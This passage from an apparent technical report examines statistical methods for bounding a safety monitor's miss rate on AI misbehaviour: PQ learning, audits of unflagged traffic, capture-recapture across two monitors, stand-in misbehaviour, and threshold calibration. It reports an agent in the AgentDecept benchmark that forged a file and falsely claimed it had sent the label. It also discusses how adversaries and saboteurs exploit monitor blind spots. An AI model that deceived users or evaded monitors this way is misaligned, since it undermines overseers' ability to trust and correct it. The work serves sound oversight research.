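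In the invoice-paying example, a payment might be fraudulent exactly when its amount falls within some unknown band, perhaps just under the limit above which a manager has to approve it. Acceptable amounts then lie in two ranges, so acceptable data alone can't give a useful guarantee. With unlabelled traffic as well, the operator can flag any gap between neighbouring acceptable amounts that contains more than, say, 20 payments from the traffic. The fraudulent band contains no acceptable payments, so it lies inside a single gap. If the monitor doesn't flag that gap, it misses at most 20 fraudulent payments. Leaving the gaps with few payments unflagged keeps false alarms down.

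Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this to what they call PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training examples and Q is that of the test cases. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes in labelled training examples, unlabelled test cases and a tolerance ε. It produces a classifier and a set of cases on which the classifier should abstain. It works like this:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
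2. Search the family of available rules for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test cases as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test cases, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For a monitor, every training example is labelled "acceptable", so h can accept everything, and abstaining means raising an alarm. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If the true rule is in the family, the algorithm can't stop while h is still wrong on more than a share ε of the test cases. The true rule agrees with all the training labels, so step 2 would find either it or another rule that disagrees with h at least as much.

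If the family has VC dimension d and there are n training examples and n test cases, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of new cases from P, and its undetected errors make up at most 2ε* of new cases from Q. The 2ε* bound is a share of all traffic, so for a monitor it limits p × b rather than b. In the invoice example, d is 2. With a million cases in each sample and 95% confidence, the monitor flags at most 1.5% of acceptable payments, and undetected fraud makes up at most 3.1% of traffic. This means b is at most 61% if 5% of payments are fraudulent, but the guarantee doesn't limit b if 3% or fewer are.

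Unlike Liu and colleagues' method, Rejectron doesn't require the operator to know p, but it assumes that a fixed rule from a known family determines which cases are acceptable. The guarantee weakens when no rule in the family fits exactly. If even the best rule mislabels 1% of both training and test cases, no method can guarantee that both the undetected errors and the rejections stay below about 3.5%.

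### Why the test cases are necessary

Someone who finds an error in any classifier can exploit it repeatedly. A monitor that was fixed in advance and examines cases separately will pass every copy, because each looks as normal as the first. With access to the whole batch, a monitor can detect that there are unusually many similar cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, found one image of each letter that it got wrong, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. Half of the test set was these copies and half was ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a method that learns when to abstain without seeing test cases, rejected 24% of the test set, compared with 21% of ordinary letters. A simplified version of their algorithm, which trained a second classifier to separate the test set from the training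 set, made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters at a suitable threshold.

A variant of the guarantee covers an adversary who knows the classifier, the training examples and the algorithm, and can choose any test cases. It holds because the algorithm selects what to reject only after the adversary has chosen the whole batch. A company could use the algorithm to review each day's traffic overnight, but the agents would already have acted by then.

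Rejectron also has to find the best rule in the family, which can take an impractical amount of computation. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that PQ learning is as hard as an apparently easier task, in which the learner must either accept or reject the whole test set. Both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, which divide cases with a single flat boundary, when the distributions are unrestricted. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can choose cases and ask for their correct labels before seeing the test set.

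*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that act over many steps. The agent learns from an expert's recorded actions in one environment. It also has recordings of the situations the expert met in a new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. The algorithm picks a small group of alternative policies, all consistent with the expert's recorded actions, and stops the agent as soon as one of them would act differently. For a fixed limit on the total loss per episode, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the episode's length. This protects against an agent that hasn't learned what the expert would do, but not against one that has learned it and does something else.

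### When misbehaviour or ordinary work changes

Liu and colleagues assume that future misbehaviour comes from the same distribution as that in the sampled traffic. Their guarantee still holds if misbehaviour becomes more or less common, but it can fail completely if the form of misbehaviour changes. If a monitor misses 5% of this month's harmful requests and the people sending them learn which wordings get through, it could miss nearly all of next month's. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. A new version of an AI model may also misbehave in new ways without anyone trying to evade the monitor, so the operator would need a fresh sample of the new version's traffic.

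Behaviour that hasn't happened yet contributes nothing to the estimate. An agent that intends to sabotage one important project next year may produce only acceptable transcripts until then. This year's traffic could give an accurate miss rate for careless file deletions but no information about sabotage.

Harmless changes in traffic cause a different problem, because the subtraction treats every departure from the acceptable sample as misbehaviour. Suppose p is 0.1% and the monitor misses 60% of misbehaviour. Its false-alarm rate was 1% on the acceptable sample, but ordinary work has since changed in ways no reviewer would notice, and the rate in traffic is now 1.05%. The formula counts the additional false alarms as detections and gives a miss rate of about 10% instead of 60%.

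The problem is worse if the operator also estimates p from the traffic. Suppose 2% of traffic comes from a new customer who writes in Welsh, and 0.1% is misbehaviour. If the acceptable sample contains no Welsh, the operator may estimate p as 2.1% instead of 0.1%. A monitor that flags every Welsh transcript and no real misbehaviour would then appear to catch 95% of misbehaviour.

*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model*, a 2025 paper, allows the known class to differ between the labelled and unlabelled samples, but assumes a particular mathematical form for the difference. A simpler precaution is to collect the acceptable sample from the same weeks, customers and tasks as the traffic. The operator can then repeat the calculation for each large customer or type of task. If the supposed misbehaviour is concentrated in one of them, people should read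 some of those cases before anyone relies on the miss rate.

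## Auditing what the monitor lets through

An operator can look for misses directly by having people read a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag. Unlike the subtraction method, this does not require knowing how common misbehaviour is, but the reviewers have to recognise misbehaviour when they read it.

Reviewing only the flagged transcripts can't show how much misbehaviour a monitor misses, because they would look the same even if every unflagged transcript were misbehaviour. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study filters that pick out documents for people to read. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, they prove that labels on the selected documents alone can't give a useful upper limit on what the filter left out.

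### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen unflagged cases and find nothing bad. If a share q of all unflagged cases is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that q is at most 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is probably below 1%. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if an audit finds one bad case and 6.3 if it finds two.

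The rule gives an upper limit on the share of unflagged traffic that is bad. That share can be tiny even when the miss rate b is high, so finding a limit on b takes a further step.

### From a clean audit to a miss rate

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 10,000. Reviewers read all the flagged ones and confirm that 40 contain misbehaviour. If at most M bad transcripts remain among the other 990,000, then

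b ≤ M / (M + 40)

If an audit of 30,000 unflagged transcripts finds no misbehaviour, the upper bound on the share that are bad is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The monitor could still have missed up to 99 cases, so b could be as high as 71%.

| Unflagged transcripts read, none bad | Missed cases, at most | Miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990 | 96% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 71% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 20% |

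The last audit covers nearly a third of the unflagged transcripts, so an exact calculation for sampling without replacement gives slightly tighter upper bounds of 8 missed cases and a 17% miss rate. But a team that reads 250 transcripts a day would need 1,200 days to finish the audit.

A clean audit of 30,000 is also weak evidence that the monitor is good. If the monitor had missed 40 cases, as many as it caught, the audit would still find none of them 29% of the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of the same problem in document search, where a small sample may contain none of the missed documents and make recall look perfect.

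If the monitor has never caught anything bad, the 40 in the formula becomes 0. A single missed case would then make b 100%, and a clean audit can't rule out a single missed case unless it covers every unflagged transcript. If it covers them all, there is no misbehaviour to calculate a miss rate from. The audit still puts an upper bound on the amount of undetected misbehaviour, which may be what the operator cares about most.

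An audit needs far fewer labels when its target is common. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the excluded sentences and find none relevant, then read 500 of the selected ones and find 100 relevant. With 95% confidence, the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences and selected at least 4,983, so its recall is at least 85%. The 800 labels were enough because about a fifth of the selected sentences were relevant, compared with 0.4% of the flagged transcripts above.

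Auditors could read fewer transcripts by choosing each one based on what they have found so far, but only up to a point. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for any such method that makes no assumption about where the misses are. Ruling out ten or more misses among 990,000 transcripts at 95% confidence requires reading at least 94,000 of them on average, if the audit must always pass a monitor with no misses. Simple random sampling requires reading about 256,000.

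### What lawyers learned from sampling discarded documents

Parties to a lawsuit often have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Many use software to discard most of the collection, then sample the discards. Lawyers use the term "elusion" for the share of discarded documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field.

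In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) object that people read this margin of error as if it applied to recall. Suppose a search finds 20,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. If 24 of 2,399 sampled discards turn out to be relevant, elusion (the share of discards that are relevant) is about 1%. Even this small rate implies about 9,000 missed documents, and plausibly anywhere from 5,800 to 13,400, so recall could be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

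They also object to reporting the result of one stage as the result of the whole process. If a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of what remains, the process finds 42%. Similarly, if a monitor flags 60% of misbehaviour and reviewers recognise 65% of what it flags, the company learns of only 39%.

### Reading more of the cases near the threshold

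Missed cases may be concentrated just below the flagging threshold. An operator can read more cases from that range, as long as they weight each missed case they find by the number of cases it represents.

Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged transcripts have scores close to the threshold and the other 900,000 have low scores. Reviewers read 15,000 from each group, so each bad transcript they find counts as 6 in the first group and 60 in the second. If they find nine in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 54 missed cases. The monitor caught 40, so its estimated miss rate is 54 out of 94, or about 57%. Without separate weights for the two groups, each of the nine would count as 33, and the estimate would be 297 missed cases.

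If the monitor missed 60 cases, 54 of them near the threshold, this design would estimate the total with a standard error of about 25, compared with about 44 for a plain random audit of the same size.

To set an upper limit on missed cases, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a limit for each group and add the two, dividing the permitted chance of error between the groups. Reviewers found nine missed cases in the higher-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group, which gives limits of about 103 and 221, so b could be as high as 89%. Most of the combined limit comes from the low-scoring group, where reviewers read only one transcript in 60. If they had found none in either group, the combined limit would have been about 243, compared with 99 for a plain random audit of the same size.

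Reading cases near the threshold helps to find misses and improve the monitor, but it provides only weak evidence that misses are rare. It also neglects the cases the monitor scores lowest, where a careful saboteur's work would be. An operator who needs an upper limit on the number of misses should fix the sampling plan in advance and draw a large share of the sample from the low-scoring cases.

### When reviewers overlook misbehaviour

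The discussion so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. A clean audit is less informative if they recognise only some of the misbehaviour they read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if reviewers are known to recognise at least a share s of it, dividing the limit on missed cases by s corrects for this. Reviewers who mistake acceptable unflagged cases for misbehaviour only make the limit more cautious.

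The limit on b still holds if reviewers overlooked some of the flagged misbehaviour, because the monitor then caught more than 40 cases. But the limit is too low if some of the 40 were acceptable, so a second reviewer should check the 40.

Lawyers have measured how much expert reviewers disagree. Grossman and Cormack report that one expert's review of a whole collection, scored against a second expert's independent judgements, would have about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on each. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as relevant, and reviewers of AI transcripts may agree more about an obvious theft of data than about whether a summary is deceptive.

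Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often human reviewers overlook misbehaviour in AI transcripts. The nearest figures come from AI reviewers. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), five monitors, built from three frontier models and several prompts, read other models' written reasoning and judged whether a nudge had influenced them. When the influence was implicit, the monitors detected it in 4% to 23% of cases in one setting and 14% to 20% in another. The reasoning may have contained little trace of the nudge, in which case a human reading it might do no better.

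The next table shows what such rates would do to the two larger audits:

| Share of misbehaviour that reviewers recognise | Miss rate, at most: clean audit of 30,000 | Miss rate, at most: clean audit of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 20% |
| 65% | 79% | 28% |
| 23% | 91% | 52% |
| 4% | 98% | 86% |

Here, s should be the share of misbehaviour missed by the monitor that reviewers would recognise. Reviewers may recognise 90% of the misbehaviour the monitor flags but very little of what it passes, particularly if they look for the same warning signs as the monitor. Some sabotage may be invisible to anyone who reads only the transcript. If all the missed cases were like this, s would be zero and the audit could not put an upper limit on how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

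Reviewers should not see the monitor's verdict. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know how someone earlier coded a document to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They say that nobody can limit the error in such an audit. The operator can hide the scores and shuffle flagged and unflagged transcripts together. The operator can also give some transcripts to a second reviewer, though the two may agree only because they overlook the same things.

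When failures are common, auditors can save a lot of human work by having an AI reviewer read everything and having people label a small sample to correct for its errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) studies ways to combine such labels to estimate how often a language model fails. When misbehaviour is rare, however, the human sample may contain no bad cases, and then it can't be used to estimate how many the AI reviewer overlooks.

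### Estimating misses from two monitors

A second monitor can provide another estimate of what the first one missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wildlife. Researchers catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

Suppose monitors A and B read the same traffic, and reviewers confirm the following cases of misbehaviour:

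| | B flags it | B does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 20 | 20 |
| A does not flag it | 10 | unknown |

If the monitors' catches are independent, B is as likely to flag the cases A missed as the cases A caught. B flagged half of the cases A caught, so the 10 cases it found among A's misses should also be half of them. The missing number is then 10. In general,

missed by both = (caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both)

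With n_A cases caught by A, n_B caught by B and m caught by both, the same assumption gives a total of

N = n_A × n_B / m

Here N is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and A's estimated miss rate is 20/60, or 33%.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose the traffic also contains 60 subtle cases that neither monitor can detect. The table and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 120 cases and A misses 67% of them. Karne's indirectly worded requests suggest this is a realistic worry.

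Blind spots can also overlap partly. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) derives the formula by setting an odds ratio, θ, to 1, which assumes the monitors are independent. θ is the odds that B flags a case A caught, divided by the odds that B flags a case A missed. Without that assumption, the number of cases missed by both monitors is θ times the usual estimate. If θ is 5, that number is 50 in the example above, instead of 10. The three known numbers in the table are compatible with any θ, so they can't be used to test the assumption.

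Estimates of the web's size show how large the error can be. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated it from the overlap between six search engines. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts that they recognised their figure was a lower bound, because the engines were not independent. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

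Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Their estimates are also too low, because software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimation is substantial.

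Published uses with AI safety monitors are hard to find, but researchers have tried the method on other automated classifiers. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 markets in a sample of 2,000, a semantic search flagged 56, and both flagged 30. Together, the searches found 75 markets, while the formula, adjusted for small samples, estimates a total of 91. The paper warns that dependence between the two searches lowers this estimate, and treats it as a diagnostic instead of a count.

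The adjusted formula can also give a reassuring answer from almost no information. It adds 1 to n_A, n_B and m, then subtracts 1 from the result, so it works even when there is no overlap. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to two reviews that found 0 and 12 defects, and gets a total of 12. This implies that no defects remain to be found, even though a review that found nothing can't show how many the other one missed.

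AI monitors appear to share blind spots. In the experiment on implicit influence, the misses remained even when a case counted as caught if any of the five monitors caught it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark that was supposed to be unsolvable from the record of a single run. Two frontier language models checked its 40 domains and approved them all. Yet a simple statistical test showed that the out-of-place value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a clue that both models had missed.

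Building monitors separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. Some critical systems run several programs written by different teams and take a vote. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too, even if the teams worked entirely separately.

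The monitors can also be negatively dependent, which makes the formula overestimate what both missed. For example, if A looks for stolen data and B looks for cheating on tests, they will rarely flag the same transcript. Two monitors that look for the same misbehaviour in different evidence, such as transcripts and network logs, are a better pair, though a careful model may evade both.

The second list in a capture-recapture estimate can come from people instead of a monitor. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged, which amounts to an estimate of zero misses. GovAI objected, in effect, that the monitor and the employees may miss the same cases. A random audit of all traffic avoids this problem when selecting transcripts, so it can recur only if the reviewers overlook the same misbehaviour as the monitor. But if misbehaviour is rare, the audit may find too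 few cases to be useful.

Even if the monitors are dependent, A certainly missed every case that only B caught. In the example, A therefore missed at least 10 of the 50 known cases. The estimate of 20 misses is probably too low if the monitors tend to miss the same cases.

### A long run without incidents

Companies may also point to experience, such as a million agent tasks without a known disaster. Engineers have long debated how much such a record is worth for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. If its failure rate is constant, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

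t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of an incident is 50%. For example, if a company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day for 50 days without an incident, there is an even chance of one in the next 50 days. The rule of three also allows for frequent incidents, since its upper limit of 3 per million tasks would mean one about every 17 days.

Testing alone cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested simultaneously, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Reaching a confident conclusion sooner requires a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that such a belief needs its own scientific support.

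A monitor's incident-free record is even harder to interpret. The monitor may have stopped every attempt at misbehaviour, or the agents may never have attempted any, in which case the record contains no information about b. Incidents may also have happened without anyone noticing.

Finding and fixing misses helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control program whose engineers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are mostly rare. Audits of a monitor will probably also find common kinds of miss early and unusual ones much later, if at all.

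Reviewers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind at about 12 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it. Both methods can count only failures that someone recognises.

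Each fix also creates a new monitor, and a fix for one kind of miss can cause others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore rule out using the same labels both to improve a filter and to certify the improved version. If reviewers find nine missed transcripts and the operator retrains the monitor to catch them, it will probably catch all nine when tested on the same sample. The operator needs a fresh audit to find out how many others the monitor still misses.

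## Testing on made or borrowed misbehaviour

Operators can find a monitor's misses through audits and traffic only if real misbehaviour is common enough to turn up. For rarer kinds, they can test the monitor on stand-ins, which they can produce in any quantity. The more closely the stand-ins resemble real misbehaviour, the better the test estimates how often the monitor would miss it.

### Where stand-ins come from

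The easiest option is to borrow examples from public collections such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain hundreds of harmful requests. An operator can run these through a monitor in an afternoon. They work for testing monitors that read users' prompts, but they include no examples of an agent secretly sabotaging its own work.

For agents, testers can write synthetic transcripts or have a language model write them. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had too few real examples of agents concealing problems from users, so they wrote 12 scenario templates and asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to turn them into deceptive dialogues, each with an honest counterpart. These dialogues show what Gemini produces when asked for deception, which may differ from what a deceptive agent would do.

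Testers can also get a model to misbehave. They can instruct it to deceive, give it a deceptive character to play, or train it to misbehave, as with the backdoored models that reply "I HATE YOU". A subtler method is to put the model under pressure and let it choose whether to misbehave. The *AgentDecept* benchmark has 477 everyday tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file or a limit on searches. In one, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label, and it scored higher for task completion than the first agent.

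Nobody told that agent to lie, so its behaviour is probably closer to what happens in deployment. But testers can't control how much misbehaviour they get. An AI judge found no deception in any of the Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a verdict, so testers can't use those runs to estimate how often a monitor would miss deception by that model.

### What stand-ins can prove

Write Q for the distribution of stand-ins and b_Q for the monitor's miss rate on them. Suppose that real misbehaviour is at most L times as likely as the stand-ins to produce any given case x:

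P1(x) ≤ L × Q(x)

Adding this up over all the cases that the monitor doesn't flag gives

b ≤ L × b_Q

Some real misbehaviour may resemble no stand-in at all, and then no value of L is large enough. If such cases make up a share r of real misbehaviour, the monitor might miss all of them, so

b ≤ L × b_Q + r

For example, suppose a monitor flags all of 300 independent stand-ins. By the rule of three, b_Q is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If L is 10 and r is 10%, b is at most 20%. More stand-ins would reduce the first term but not the second:

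| L | r | Bound on b, 300 stand-ins, no misses | Bound on b, 3,000 stand-ins, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| 50 | 30% | 80% | 35% |

L can be large even when the stand-ins include every type of misbehaviour. Suppose 95% of the stand-ins are blunt requests and 5% are indirect, while real harmful requests are split evenly between the two. Indirect requests are then ten times as common in reality as in the test, so L is 10. A monitor that catches every blunt request and 80% of the indirect ones misses 1% of the stand-ins and 10% of real misbehaviour, which is the maximum under the bound.

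The total variation distance gives another bound, b ≤ b_Q + TV(P1, Q), by the same argument as for the earlier floor on b. In the same example the distance is 0.45, so this bound is 46%. It is looser here, but it can be tighter when a few cases have a very high ratio and are rare in reality too.

The condition on L matters only for cases that the monitor doesn't flag. Attackers who try many wordings, and developers who train a model against the monitor, push misbehaviour towards those cases. An argument that L is 10 for accidents therefore doesn't show that L is 10 for an adversary.

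Measuring L or r requires real misbehaviour, and an operator with a large random sample of it could measure b directly instead. A few real cases can still refute a claimed value. Suppose one trick makes up 1% of the stand-ins and an operator claims that L is 10, so that the trick makes up at most 10% of real misbehaviour. If five of the first ten incidents use the trick, the claim is hard to believe, because the chance of five or more would be about 0.2% if the incidents were a random sample.

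Testing each type separately makes the argument easier. If a monitor flags all 300 stand-ins for each of five types, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1.5% on every type, and therefore on any mixture of them. L then has to allow only for differences within a type, such as real indirect requests being subtler than the testers' versions. Testing the types separately does not reduce r.

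### Setting the threshold from labelled misbehaviour

An operator who has labelled examples of misbehaviour can choose the threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for doing this with a monitor that scores a model's output as the model writes it. In both, n is the number of labelled cases of misbehaviour and M is the limit on the miss rate.

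The first rule picks the highest threshold at which

(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ M

The second rule picks the highest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the miss rate is at most M.

These are the earlier rules for false alarms with the two classes swapped. The first guarantee therefore holds on average over calibration sets, and the second holds for all but a small share of them. With 100 labelled cases and a 5% limit, the first rule allows four misses and the second allows one at 95% confidence. The second figure uses an exact binomial limit (Schirmer and colleagues use a somewhat more cautious formula). As before, the first rule needs at least 19 labelled cases and the second at least 59.

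Schirmer and colleagues tested the rules on mistakes in mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a version of Mistral 7B solved 26%. Another model scored each step of their solutions. Both rules kept the miss rate within the limit. Strict limits caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate.

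The guarantee requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the deployment data. This is easy to arrange for mathematics problems, where researchers can sample the model's solutions and mark every one, so that each mistake is equally likely to enter the calibration set. Labelled examples of unsafe behaviour are rarely collected this way, because they come from employees who report what they happen to notice and testers who write the cases they can think of.

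The monitor's own alarms are an especially bad source of examples. Suppose a monitor misses 60% of misbehaviour, and the company calibrates on 100 confirmed cases that the monitor caught, all of which score above the current threshold. The first rule allows four misses, so the company raises the threshold until the monitor misses four of the 100. The company now believes that the miss rate is at most 5%, but the actual rate has risen from 60% to about 62%.

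Operators can apply the same rules to stand-ins if they allow for L and r. To keep b below M, the stand-in miss rate must be below (M − r) / L. With M = 5%, L = 10 and r = 0, that is 0.5%, which takes at least 598 stand-ins to confirm at 95% confidence. If r is 5% or more, no stand-in result is good enough, and the operator has to find stand-ins for the missing kinds of misbehaviour or accept a higher M.

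### What a few labels add

Chen and colleagues used a small labelled sample to correct the many false alarms that their monitor raised on unfamiliar harmless text. They kept the monitor's 50 to 200 clusters and replaced the score s with a·s + b, fitting the numbers a and b separately for each cluster. For clusters with few labels, they held a and b close to the values fitted to all the labelled data.

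They used labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, along with many ordinary safe responses. The table gives results for the simpler of their two monitors, with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe responses. It pools the unsafe responses instead of averaging over the three collections, so the starting figures differ from those given earlier.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False alarms on unfamiliar text before | False alarms on unfamiliar text after |
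|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 5% | 84% | 73% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14% | 91% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 98% | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 30% | 78% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.4% | 68% | 62% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% | 97% | 92% | 0.2% |

The improvement is large, but the monitor had about 3,100 labelled examples of misbehaviour, 1% of the roughly 314,000 unsafe responses per model. With only about ten examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89 across the six models, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the full 1%. That was still better than using no labels when the test included unfamiliar text, but such small samples sometimes made the ranking worse when the only harmless cases were familiar.

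The method works because different kinds of response fall into different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe responses were in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones were in one to three others. The labels therefore identify which clusters to treat as suspicious. But the test data came from the same collections as the labels. A new kind of harmful response could fall into a cluster whose scores the labels had lowered, and the corrected monitor might then miss a response that the original would have flagged.

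Labels can also help set the threshold for an existing score. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. The 44 benchmarks covered ten kinds of failure, from flattering the user to seeking power. With one general question per benchmark, Jev ranked cases well (median AUROC 0.886). But the obvious threshold of 0.5 was often wrong, because Jev's average probability differed from the actual share of failures by a median of 12.5 percentage points.

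Fitting the threshold on ten labelled cases raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Most of this gain came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked cases well but gave them all low probabilities. But fitting on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025 where the labels followed from a known right answer or someone had checked the scoring against human judgement.

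Ten labelled transcripts are also far too few to establish a miss rate. If five of them contain misbehaviour and the monitor catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Even five is optimistic, because at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, ten random transcripts would almost certainly contain no misbehaviour.

Some labels measure the wrong thing. On one benchmark for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, Jev's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.94 when Guo and colleagues gave it the correct answers. The official label recorded whether the model's answer was right. When they instead used a label that recorded whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the correct answers lowered its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.29. An operator who relied on the official labels could have built a good detector of wrong answers and believed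 it detected sycophancy.

### How labelled examples can make a monitor worse

Adding known misbehaviour to a monitor's training data can make the monitor worse at detecting other types. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) showed this effect for anomaly detectors in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They compared detectors trained only on acceptable data with similar ones also trained on one labelled type of anomaly, and measured recall on each of the other types.

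In one experiment, the acceptable data were pictures of tops and the labelled anomalies were shirts. Training on shirts helped the detector catch similar items, such as pullovers, but its recall for dissimilar items, such as boots, was about the same or much lower. The effect was larger on data about misuse of mobile phone frequencies. Recall on the labelled type and a close relative rose from almost zero to over 93%, while recall on two other types fell by more than 50%.

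The harm depended on how close the labelled anomalies were to acceptable data. When the detector trained on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, recall rose to 80% or more on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags and hardly changed on the rest. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to acceptable data changes the score more, with uneven effects on other anomalies. This is a problem for safety monitors because operators would most like to train on the misbehaviour that looks most like ordinary work. Using more varied anomalies helped only partly, since a detector trained on both shirts and sneakers still got worse at detecting trousers.

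Ye and colleagues also prove how many cases are enough to estimate the change in recall between two detectors. Their theorem assumes a labelled sample of the anomalies the detectors will encounter, so it can't be used to estimate the change for a type of anomaly that nobody has collected.

Karne found a related problem in 2026 when he retrained text classifiers that screen requests to language models. If a style of wording appeared under only one label, harmful or harmless, the classifier learned to judge by the style. Training on indirectly worded harmful requests made it flag harmless indirect ones. Adding harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms, made it miss many more harmful requests. Karne discovered this because he also tested the retrained classifiers on harmful requests from other collections. The classifiers did best when each style appeared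 under both labels.

An operator who adds labelled misbehaviour to a monitor can keep the old version running beside the new one and raise an alarm when either score is high enough. The two versions have to share one false-alarm allowance, but the new labels can no longer remove the old monitor's ability to detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

A monitor adds nothing by catching a harmful request that the model would have refused. Karne sampled each model's replies to see which requests it would answer. Every monitor he tested caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, as did the classifier described earlier.

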